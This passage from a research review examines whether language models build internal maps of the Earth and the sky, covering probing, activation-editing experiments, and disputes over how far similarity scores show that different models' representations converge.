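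These neurons clearly affect what the model writes. But a neuron for hot climates would produce the first list as well as a neuron for latitude would, and a neuron for "European" would produce the second. The ten worst cases are also weak evidence of how often the neuron matters. Gurnee and Tegmark did a more informative experiment with time. They set a neuron to a series of values and watched the predicted decade of a song, film or book change. They report no equivalent experiment for space.

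### Moving a city

A stronger test is to edit a model's internal representation of a place so that it encodes a chosen wrong location, then check whether the model's answers change to match. Almost any damage to the model can make an answer wrong, but it is unlikely to produce the specific wrong answer that fits the new location.

Chen and colleagues came close to testing whether GPT-Neo uses its map. They asked the model to complete sentences of the form "… is located in the country of" and changed the city's activation at layer 12. They used a probe that predicts coordinates to find a small change that would bring the predicted position closer to the true one, applied it, and repeated this 80 times. Accuracy in naming the country rose by only 0.18 percentage points. When they moved the predicted position away from the true one instead, accuracy fell almost to zero.

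Chen and colleagues interpret the large fall as evidence that the model uses the position, and the tiny gain as a sign that it was already doing nearly as well as it could. A less interesting explanation is that a push towards the true position can go no further than that position, while a push away from it has no limit and may take the activation so far outside its normal range that it disrupts much more than geography. An equally large push in a random direction would distinguish the two explanations. They tested random changes in a different experiment, where these had no effect, but they describe no such test for this one.

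The other experiment used a separate classifier, trained to name a city's country from GPT-Neo's last layer. Changing Tokyo's activation so that the probe placed it at Buenos Aires raised the classifier's scores for Argentina and Brazil and lowered those for Japan, China and South Korea. This pattern is expected if the model uses a map, and it is hard to explain as damage to the activation. But the shift was too small to change the classifier's answer, and the experiment measured the classifier's output rather than GPT-Neo's own.

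Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Monotonic Representation of Numeric Properties in Language Models*, edited activations in a more controlled way. They studied six properties, including latitude and longitude, using 1,000 well-known people or places for each. They looked for directions in the activations that predict the number the model gives when asked, whether or not that number is right. In Llama-2-13B, a few directions predicted every property well except elevation. They then moved activations along these directions but kept them within their natural range, which avoids the main problem with pushing an activation ever further away.

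The model's answers generally moved with the edits. The worked example is the philosopher Karl Popper, whose birth year the unedited model correctly gave as 1902. Increasingly large edits along one direction changed the answer to 1929, 1957, 1968 and 2012, while edits the other way changed it to 1882 and 1880. Edits along other directions worked less smoothly. Along the direction that best predicts birth years, the answer was 1883 after one edit, 1619 after a slightly larger one, and 1888 after an even larger one.

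These edits are good evidence that a model's stated number depends on a readable direction. If the model uses a map, changing the latitude direction to move a Spanish town 15 degrees south should also change the model's answers about the town's country, climate, neighbours and route to Paris. If only the stated latitude changed, the direction would be more like an entry in a table than a position on a map.

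An edit that works in one prompt may not work in another. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that pushing activations along the same direction could have opposite effects in an empty prompt and in the middle of a conversation. That result concerns whether statements are factual, not geography, but the same could happen when a researcher switches from questions about latitude to questions about land.

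*Linear Spatial World Models Emerge in Large Language Models* (2025) also used a probe on small imagined scenes to find directions in a model's activations that represent where objects lie relative to one another. Changing the activations along these directions changed the model's answers about whether one object was, for example, to the left of another, though this worked less well for "in front of". Such experiments show that language models can use a spatial arrangement described in the prompt, which is different from a map of the Earth learned in training.

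In May 2026, Zhou, McCoy and Frank noted in *Causal Interventions on Continuous Variables* that most causal interventions had targeted features with a few separate values, such as singular and plural. Position is continuous, so testing a model's map requires interventions on continuous variables, which are less developed. Their method successfully edits a continuous variable, but they applied it to the grammatical preferences of verbs.

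### Features for places and distances

Some researchers look for geography in a model without fitting a probe to coordinates, since the probe itself could create the map. In *Geospatial Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, De Sabbata, Mizzaro and Roitero (2025) applied a sparse autoencoder to Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.2. This second network learns to rebuild each of the model's activations as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. They measured spatial autocorrelation, which is high when nearby places have similar values, and found that some features responded to place names in patterns that followed the places' locations. A feature that responds only to towns in one part of Italy would also score high, so the result is as consistent with a patchwork of regions as with a continuous map.

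In a follow-up paper, *Exploring Geographic Relative Space in Large Language Models through Activation Patching*, De Sabbata, Baiju and colleagues (2026) describe evidence from probes and sparse autoencoders as only preliminary and turn to interventions. They gave the two-billion-parameter Gemma 2 sentences that place a British town "near the city of" somewhere, and others that place it a stated distance away, from five to a thousand miles. They then copied activations from the "near" sentence into the distance sentence and measured how far this moved the model's next-word predictions towards those for "near".

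Copying had the most effect in the early layers, at the last word of the number, such as "hundred". The effect was generally larger for longer distances, though smaller for exactly a hundred or a thousand miles. So the model uses the stated distance when it predicts a city. The experiment doesn't show whether it uses a map to do this, because the researchers compared the probabilities of words, not the positions of the cities named. A direct test would be to check whether the cities the model gives a high probability lie about 50 miles away when the sentence says 50. De Sabbata and colleagues also call these results preliminary.

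### Place names and bare coordinates

Nearly all of this evidence comes from place names, but the land-or-water questions contain only numbers. A model could have a good map of named places and still be unable to use it when given a latitude and longitude. Wongso and colleagues found a gap between names and coordinates for night lights, which suggests that models connect coordinates to places only weakly, at least for fine detail.

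Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026) published the most detailed study of the internals of models given coordinates, *From Geographic Memory to Spatial Generalization in Large Language Models*. They trained gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3.5-9B and Gemma-4-12B to describe the neighbourhood at a given location, using descriptions from Airbnb listings in Los Angeles and London. Some versions received the coordinates as text, and others received a list of 144 numbers that changes smoothly across the city. The researchers tested each version at locations from the training data and in districts they had left out.

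Text was the best format overall for repeating what the model had learned about familiar locations. In the missing districts, the smooth numbers did better in both cities and for all three models on the main measure of similarity to the real descriptions, usually by a small margin. Chu and colleagues' explanation is that neighbouring points can differ in several digits when written as text, while distant points can share most of them. Written coordinates therefore work well as labels for memorised facts but are a poor guide to what is nearby. Even so, models given text did better in the missing districts than a program that copied the descriptions of the four nearest known locations, so they had learned some geography from the digits.

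Before this training, the models showed little order. When Chu and colleagues sorted the activations for different locations into groups and coloured a map of the city by group, the colours were scattered almost at random. The models' descriptions were also about as close to the real ones as a randomly chosen listing was, and sometimes less close. That comparison somewhat favours the random listing, because it already has the style of an Airbnb listing.

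These findings are about geography at the scale of streets rather than continents. A single 2-degree pixel would cover all of Los Angeles, so a model could scatter the city's districts and still place the point on the coast of California. But the findings show that a model can receive exact coordinates without arranging its activations to match them, even though its training data probably included a great deal about both cities.

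To find out whether a model uses the same map for names and coordinates, a researcher could compare the activation for a bare coordinate with those for the towns around it. A more convincing test would fit a probe using names only and then apply it to coordinates. The probe would have to predict something the prompt doesn't state, such as the country or the local language, because a coordinate prompt already contains the latitude. Better still, a researcher could replace part of the activation for a point in the Atlantic with the corresponding part for a town in Germany. If the model then answered "Land", it would be using the same information for the land-or-water question as for the name. A control would have to use a named patch of sea, because inserting any town might make the model more likely to say "Land".

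### Do a model's answers fit one map?

A model that used a single map would make related mistakes. Madrid lies between Lisbon and Barcelona, about 500 km from each. If a model's map had Madrid 100 km too far east, its answers should give roughly 600 km to Lisbon, 400 km to Barcelona, and a longitude for Madrid a little over one degree too far east. A model that had memorised the two distances separately might get both wrong, but we wouldn't expect one to be too long and the other too short by the same amount.

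Scoring each answer against the truth doesn't show whether a model's errors are related. *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?* (2023), for example, looked at models' knowledge of locations, distances and areas, but a model can be equally accurate about all three without deriving them from one map. Comparing the errors in different answers with each other is more informative.

The land-or-water maps suggest some cases to test. For example, the largest Qwen 2.5 model draws Australia far too large. If this reflects its internal map, the model should also overestimate the distance from Perth to Brisbane, which is about 3,600 km. If it gives the right distance, the error probably comes from how it handles coordinates.

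Decoupes and Guille found an error that would suit this test. Some Mistral and Llama models fail to write negative longitudes, so they reflect towns in western France across the Greenwich meridian. Brest, at about 4.5° W, would move to 4.5° E, about 660 km away and east of Paris. If one of these models still answers that Brest is west of Paris, the error is in how it writes the number, not in its map. A land-or-water map could contain similar errors when a model misreads a minus sign or the letter W.

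There are reasons to doubt that a model always has exactly one map. Park's network sometimes stored the invented cities of Atlantis apart from the cities it already knew. Another reader of jacob_drori's post pointed to a model trained on New York taxi journeys. Researchers reconstructed the street map it had learned and found flaws in it. Large language models learn about places from atlases, novels, weather reports and tables of coordinates, and nothing in their training requires them to combine all of this into one map. A model might use one rough map for names, a partly separate one for coordinates, and memorised figures for famous distances. Anyone comparing two models would then have to specify which of these they were comparing.

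## Whether the maps inside different models match

We fit latitude and longitude probes to the same real coordinates whichever model we study. If the probes succeed on both Llama and Mistral, maps of their predictions will therefore look alike, however differently the two models arrange the places internally.

In a simple example, four towns lie at the corners of a square, each 1 unit east or west of the centre and 1 unit north or south of it. Model A stores these two coordinates for each town. Model B stores them too, but with the east–west coordinate multiplied by five. Probes recover every position perfectly from both models, because the probe for B can multiply the east–west coordinate by one fifth. Yet B's towns form a long, thin rectangle, and rotating and uniformly rescaling A's square to fit it as closely as possible accounts for only 69 per cent of the variation in B's positions.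 The CKA between the two models is 0.73.

Real activations also reflect much besides position, such as a town's fame or the language of its name. If two models contained identical small maps but their activations mostly reflected these other things, a score for the whole activation would miss the match. The probes' predictions, on the other hand, could agree just because both probes were fitted to the Earth. One way round this is to subtract each town's true position from both predictions and compare the errors. If both models put Tbilisi too far west, they share something other than the truth. But regression can also create shared errors because it pulls uncertain predictions towards the average place, so two unrelated models would both put remote islands too close to the middle of the map.

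### A rotation fitted on some places and tested on others

A direct test leaves latitude and longitude out of the fitting. We run the same few thousand place names through both models. Each row of $X$ is model A's activation for one place, the matching row of $Y$ is model B's, and we subtract the average from both. We then want the rotation $R$ that brings $XR$ as close as possible to $Y$. It comes from the singular value decomposition, which splits any matrix into a rotation, a stretch along the axes and another rotation:

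$$X^\top Y = U\Sigma V^\top, \qquad R = UV^\top.$$

Leaving out the stretch $\Sigma$ gives the best rotation, with reflections allowed. Finally, we rotate A's activations for places not used in the fitting and check whether each lands near B's activation for the same place.

In a space with thousands of dimensions, random points lie almost at right angles, so a rotation can bring one random set of points fairly close to another on the points used for fitting. The test therefore needs a control that pairs each place in model A with the wrong place in model B, and a comparison with the best unrestricted linear map, which can stretch and skew as well as rotate. It should also leave whole countries out of the fit at a time. Otherwise, a rotation fitted on Paris and Marseille could put Lyon in roughly the right area just by matching the two models' tags for France.

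None of the closest studies fits a rotation between two model families' maps of the Earth. Some compare words or stars instead, and others fit a separate probe to each model.

### The same test on ordinary words

Murphy and Brostow (2026), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space*, fitted rotations between models from five families (Pythia, Qwen3, OLMo-2, Llama 3 and Gemma 3). For each word, they calculated the direction in a model's activations that most increases the model's tendency to produce that word, immediately or later in the text. Adding this vector to the activations also affects other words. For example, adding the vector for "dog" should increase the probability of "puppy" more than that of "carburetor".

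Each rotation was fitted on 6,000 words, then used to carry the vectors for 300 new words from one model into another. The rotated vectors had much the same side effects on 2,499 other words as the second model's own vectors. Across 56 pairings, the rank correlation between the two sets of side effects was 0.78 in the middle layers and 0.72 in the late ones. With shuffled words, it was zero or slightly negative. The best linear map scored 0.85 and 0.78, so a rotation reached about 92 per cent of the best map's correlation. Most of the remaining gain came from stretching along the axes, which is the kind of change that turns a square into a rectangle.

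Word statistics do not seem to fully explain the agreement. In late layers, the average CKA between the models' word vectors was 0.78. It fell only to 0.72 after Murphy and Brostow removed what co-occurrence counts and a standard set of static embeddings could predict.

Their paper also explains why language models have less of the freedom that Braun and colleagues found in linear networks, where the internal geometry can change while the output stays the same. The layers of a language model rescale each activation to a standard length before using it. Apart from a small technicality, only rotations, reflections and uniform changes of scale are compatible with this rescaling. A model therefore can't stretch its internal space in one direction and undo the stretch in the next layer. This fixes the angles inside each model, but two separately trained models can still have different angles.

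These results give some support to the convergence view, but they provide little evidence about maps. Murphy and Brostow used only lower-case words that are a single token in all five families, which excludes capitalized place names such as "Paris" and "Ouagadougou". A rotation could also do well by lining up animals with animals and tools with tools, a weakness the vec2vec results share.

Rotations also worked between language models and image classifiers trained on photographs and category labels, without any text. All 437 pairings succeeded in both directions. But a rotated vector moved the receiving model only 20 to 23 per cent as far as that model's own vector did, so language models match image classifiers much less closely than they match each other.

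### How much of a similarity score is chance

Huh and colleagues found that more capable language models resemble vision models more closely. Three papers from 2026 reach different conclusions about how much of that trend comes from how similarity is scored.

A high CKA can mean very little. We can find its chance level by shuffling the items, so that we compare Lisbon in one model with a random city in the other. On average over all shuffles, Shi and colleagues show, the score is

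$$\text{chance CKA} = \frac{\sqrt{p_A\,p_B}}{m-1},$$

where $m$ is the number of items and $p$ is a model's effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which its activations vary substantially. The six toy cities had one number each, so $p$ is 1 and the chance level is 0.2. Their CKA of 0.26 was therefore barely better than chance. At the other extreme, if two models assign 4,096 purely random numbers to each of 1,024 items, the effective dimension is about 819 and the CKA comes to about 0.80, although the models have nothing in common.

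Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, identify this as one of two ways in which bigger models get higher scores without matching any better. The other is comparing every layer of one model with every layer of the other and reporting the best match. Two models with 32 layers each have 1,024 pairs of layers to compare, and deeper models have more, which makes a high score by chance more likely.

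Their null model is that the two sets of representations are unrelated. To simulate it, they shuffle the items, using the same shuffle for every layer, and find the best-matching layers again. After many shuffles they take the level $c$ that only 5 per cent of the shuffled scores exceed, and replace the real score $s$ with

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\!\left(\frac{s-c}{1-c},\,0\right).$$

A score no better than $c$ becomes 0, and a perfect score stays at 1.

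Gröger and colleagues applied this calibration to 204 pairs, each with one language model and one vision model, using 1,024 captioned images. Calibration reduced the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For a score based on rotations, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, but for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. They conclude that models converge on which items are near each other but not on the overall geometry, and they call this the Aristotelian representation hypothesis.

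Shuffling all the cities together would be too easy a test, because two models that represented only each city's continent would pass it comfortably. Gröger and colleagues warn that grouped items need restricted shuffles, and cities are grouped by country. Shuffling cities only within each country would test whether two models agree about anything finer than the country.

### Neighbours, trees and distances

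In September 2026, *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* objected that going from neighbour overlap to CKA changes both the scale of the comparison and whether exact distances count. The paper keeps the same null model and 204 pairs but adds a global score that ignores exact distances. This score is the share of links that two models' minimum spanning trees have in common, where a minimum spanning tree is the shortest set of links that connects all the items.

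After calibration, all 204 pairs agreed more than chance predicts on both neighbours and trees, and both kinds of agreement generally rose with the size of the language model. The researchers then made the scores depend on distance. They gave each shared link a weight of

$$w = \exp\!\left(-\frac{|\log d_A - \log d_B|}{\tau}\right),$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are its lengths in the two models, after putting both on a common scale, and a smaller $\tau$ makes the test stricter. At $\tau = 1$, neighbour overlap kept 86 per cent of its original value. At 0.1 it kept 39 per cent, and at 0.01 only 6 per cent. The tree score fell almost identically, and the rise with model size flattened out. The conclusion is that models converge on relations, both local and global, but much less on distances.

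The strictest of those settings gives two lengths that differ by 1 per cent a weight of only 0.37. All three figures for neighbour overlap are close to what we would get if the lengths differed by about 16 per cent on average, with small differences more common than large ones. Distances in spaces with many dimensions tend to bunch around one value, so 16 per cent may be a large part of their range.

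The following month, Shi and colleagues challenged the claim about global relations. A minimum spanning tree always includes each item's link to its nearest neighbour, so two trees share many links whenever the models agree on nearest neighbours. In the six-city example, model B put Japan between Spain and Egypt, yet the two trees share three of their five links: Lisbon–Madrid, Alexandria–Cairo and Osaka–Tokyo. They differ only in the two links between continents, which are the ones that reveal the shape of the map. In the real data, nearest-neighbour links made up about 88 per cent of the shared links. The remaining links matched more often than expected by chance in nearly all pairs, but it was not established that this matching increases with model size.

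### Can calibration hide real convergence?

Shi and colleagues also dispute the result that started the argument. CKA for shuffled items is highest in the layers with the largest effective dimension, so these layers set the threshold $c$, even if the real match is best in other layers. Suppose a small model has a best score of 0.30 and a threshold of 0.10, and a larger one has 0.36 and 0.20. The calibrated scores are 0.22 and 0.20, so the larger model scores lower even though its best layers match better.

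They measured the trend within four families of language models, as the rank correlation between a model's size and its CKA with vision models.

| Family | Trend before calibration | Trend after calibration |
|---|---|---|
| BLOOMZ | 0.89 | −0.02 |
| LLaMA-1 | 0.68 | −0.85 |
| OpenLLaMA | 0.88 | 0.18 |
| Pythia | 0.93 | 0.89 |

Pythia kept its trend because its scores grew faster than its threshold. When Shi and colleagues instead calibrated a fixed layer, in the middle or at the end, the trend kept its direction in all four families. It also hardly changed with debiased CKA, the version Murphy and Brostow used, which has a chance level of zero for every layer. Shi and colleagues conclude that global convergence remains an open question, which seems right. Their own evidence for it is thin because LLaMA-1 and OpenLLaMA came in only three sizes each, too few to rule out chance.

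They also tested the effect of cutting off extreme values in the activations, which Huh and colleagues had done before comparing models. Without that step, the BLOOMZ trends in the middle layers reversed, from 0.70 to −1.00 for CKA and from 0.84 to −0.92 for neighbour overlap. So even the trend that survived calibration can depend on how researchers treat a few extreme values.

Measured overlap also depends on the number of items compared. With ten neighbours per item, the median overlap between vision and language models fell from 0.091 among 256 images to 0.0085 among 16,384. *Back into Plato's Cave* had reported such a drop and taken it as a sign that models share only coarse structure. Shi and colleagues reply that at least part of the drop comes from a change of scale, because ten neighbours cover a smaller area when the items are denser. For example, a city's ten nearest neighbours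 among 100 cities may be spread over a continent, while its ten nearest among Gurnee and Tegmark's 39,585 places may all be in one county. Four pairs of Pythia models that differed only in their random starting points lost almost no overlap as the set grew, so very similar models can also agree on fine detail.

This dispute is about whether similarity grows with model size, and it mostly concerns comparisons of text with images, which should be harder to match than text with text. Nobody in it compared two language models' maps of cities. Two language models could share a map of the Earth even if CKA between text and images never rose.

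### Agreement on the question but not on the answer

*Convergence Without Understanding* (Usama and Chang, May 2026) compares language models with each other. Usama and Chang gave 16 models from eight families, with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, 800 problems in mathematics, science, common sense and popular misconceptions. For the 14 smaller models, they split the layers at the point where a probe could first predict whether the answer would be right. The average CKA between models was 0.875 before that point and 0.274 after it. They conclude that the models encode their inputs alike but reason differently.

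If that holds for geography, two models could have matching arrangements of place names in their middle layers and still compute their answers to land-or-water questions differently. But late layers also prepare the next word. If one model is about to begin its reply with "The" and another with "To", their activations may differ even when they have computed the same thing. This may explain why Murphy and Brostow, who compared directions for particular words instead of activations at the end of a problem, found growing agreement in late layers.

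A control experiment makes the high early score harder to interpret. Untrained models, with random weights, had an average CKA of 0.864 with each other, compared with 0.612 for the trained ones, so training apparently made the models less alike. Usama and Chang attribute much of the similarity to the common design of transformers. They did not use shuffled data to estimate the score expected by chance, which could be considerable with 800 problems and thousands of numbers per activation. An untrained network's activations also reflect features of the text, such as repeated words, so two untrained models might both put "New York" near "New Orleans". Any comparison of place maps should therefore include untrained copies of both models.

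Usama and Chang also found that models were more alike on problems that most of them failed (0.897) than on those that most solved (0.830), except in mathematics, where the order was reversed. This only superficially matches the land-or-water maps, in which the cruder ones resemble one another, because Usama and Chang compared the same models on different problems, whereas the map comparison is between weaker and stronger models on the same problem.

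### Seven models and the night sky

*Sky sphere representation in language models* (Berdnikov and Liokumovich, 2026) comes closest to comparing maps across model families, though it covers the sky rather than the Earth. It tests seven models with 32 to 235 billion parameters: two from Qwen3, two from Mistral, and one each from the Llama, GLM and gpt-oss families. The 188 objects tested are 85 bright stars, the 88 official constellations and 15 others, such as the Orion Nebula. Each object appears in 25 unfinished sentences about its surroundings, such as "the closest constellation to X is".

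They reduced the activations to their first eight principal components and fitted a linear map from these to positions on a sphere. They then predicted each object's position using a map fitted to all the other objects. This worked well in every model except gpt-oss-120b. In the other models, the best $R^2$ ranged from 0.65 to 0.85, and the lowest typical error ranged from 12 to 21 degrees, roughly the radius of a constellation. Random guesses would typically miss by 90 degrees.

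This is better evidence than most probe results, because a probe with only eight weights succeeds only if position is among the main ways the activations vary. The sky's equivalent of longitude jumps from 360 degrees back to 0, and a flat chart would have an edge there. Berdnikov and Liokumovich found no sign of that edge in the first eight components. This removes one possible obstacle to a match, namely that some models might use a flat chart and others a sphere.

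However, the sphere depends heavily on the prompt. When the prompts were about an object's age, discovery or brightness, it almost disappeared from the first eight components and was weak even in the first 32. The models may therefore construct it only when a prompt is about an object's neighbours.

The exception, gpt-oss-120b, shows that a model's answers reveal little about its internal map. When asked for coordinates directly, it placed more than 70 per cent of the objects within 1 degree, about as well as the other models that could reason before answering, but the sphere was much weaker in its activations. Berdnikov and Liokumovich suspected that this was because their unfinished sentences were unlike its training data, which used a special chat format, but putting the sentences into that format weakened the sphere further. In the other reasoning models too, the stated coordinates were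 far more accurate than the sphere. The stated coordinates must come from elsewhere in the model, or from information in a form that a linear map of a few components can't read.

All seven fits are separate, and each could stretch the sphere as freely as the probe for the rectangle of towns did. The study therefore shows that six models contain a readable sphere, but not that the six spheres match.

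### The same waves in five of the seven

*Group-Invariant Statistics Determine Embedding Geometry* (Storan, Tolias and Miolane, 2026) comes closer to comparing shapes. It extends the theory of Karkada and colleagues from lines and grids to other shapes, including the sphere. Suppose the rate at which two stars' names appear together depends only on the angle between the stars and falls smoothly as that angle grows. The main components of the names' word vectors should then be spherical harmonics in order of degree. The first three, of degree 1, together form an ordinary sphere.

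Storan and colleagues found this order of degrees in five of the seven models. In Mistral Large 2, which they describe in detail, the first four components contain the three degree-1 waves, and the extra dimension largely reflects the difference between stars and constellations. The next four components are mostly degree 2, and then degree 3 appears. They aligned the best three-dimensional slice of the first four components with the true sky, using only rotation and uniform scaling. The average cosine between an object's position in the model and its real position was 0.92, compared with 0.12 for shuffled objects.

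That is the rotation test with the real sky in place of a second model. If another model matched the sky equally well, the two models would have to match each other closely, since both would be rotated copies of the same sphere. Only Mistral has a detailed result, but the activations already exist, so fitting rotations between the models should take little work.

The common order of degrees is weaker evidence than it seems, because the theory predicts it for any smooth decline with the angle. The models could also hold the same waves in different proportions. Suppose two models have only degree-1 and degree-2 waves, and each degree-2 wave has a fifth of the variance of a degree-1 wave in one model and three fifths in the other. Their CKA is still about 0.92, but no rotation turns one map into the other, because they differ by a stretch along the axes. Murphy and Brostow found a similar kind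 of difference between models' word vectors.

Storan and colleagues also looked for the sphere in ordinary text. In four old astronomy books totaling 131,000 tokens, co-occurrence counts alone gave an average cosine of 0.55 with the true sky, against 0.22 for shuffled objects. Some agreement was likely, because they had picked these four from 24 books for mentioning nearby objects together. A sample of Wikipedia 130 times as long showed almost no trace of the pattern, presumably because many of the names have other uses there. In simulations, the sphere became as clear as it is in Mistral with 32 to 64 times as much text like that in the four books. A few million words of stargazing guides might therefore be enough for every model to learn the same map of the sky. This fits the text-statistics view, and also the shared-documents view if all the developers collected the same guides.

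The Earth may be a harder case, because cities also appear together in text for reasons that have little to do with distance, such as a common language or sport.

### Text embeddings and photographs

Researchers could also look for a match among text-embedding models from several companies. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* uses a method that needs hardly any fitting. It takes a few pairs of places from opposite ends of the world, subtracts one place's vector from the other's in each pair, and ranks every other place along the resulting direction. With two pairs, the ranking of famous places had a correlation of 0.80 with latitude and 0.94 with longitude. The Statue of Liberty ended up far from New York, perhaps because it has many replicas or because "statue" and "liberty" are common words.

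These geographic results all come from one Google model. The paper compares models from different companies only on time. A Voyage AI model put 32 years of American presidential speeches in order with a rank correlation of 0.79, while OpenAI's model scored 0.59. OpenAI's model did better on speeches by Democratic presidents alone, scoring 0.80 to Voyage AI's 0.71. Two embedding models can evidently both contain a readable timeline and still order the same texts quite differently.

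Locatelli, Tonucci and colleagues (2026), in *Textual Supervision Enhances Geospatial Representations in Vision-Language Models*, fitted latitude and longitude probes to models that process photographs. For the larger models trained on both text and images, the average $R^2$ was above 0.4, and it reached about 0.8 for landmarks and street scenes. For models trained on images alone, it was mostly below 0.3. Of two models trained on the same collection, the one that also used the captions did better than the one that used only the pictures, even though the image-only model was more than ten times as large.

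The models largely agreed on which kinds of photograph were easy to place. They all did well on streets, buildings and landmarks, and badly on close-ups of objects. This agreement is weak evidence of a shared representation, because a picture of a spoon contains few clues about its location for any model. Photographs of signs and writing are more informative, because only the models trained with text could place them with any success. So how much geography a model could find in the same picture depended on its training data as well as on what the world is like.
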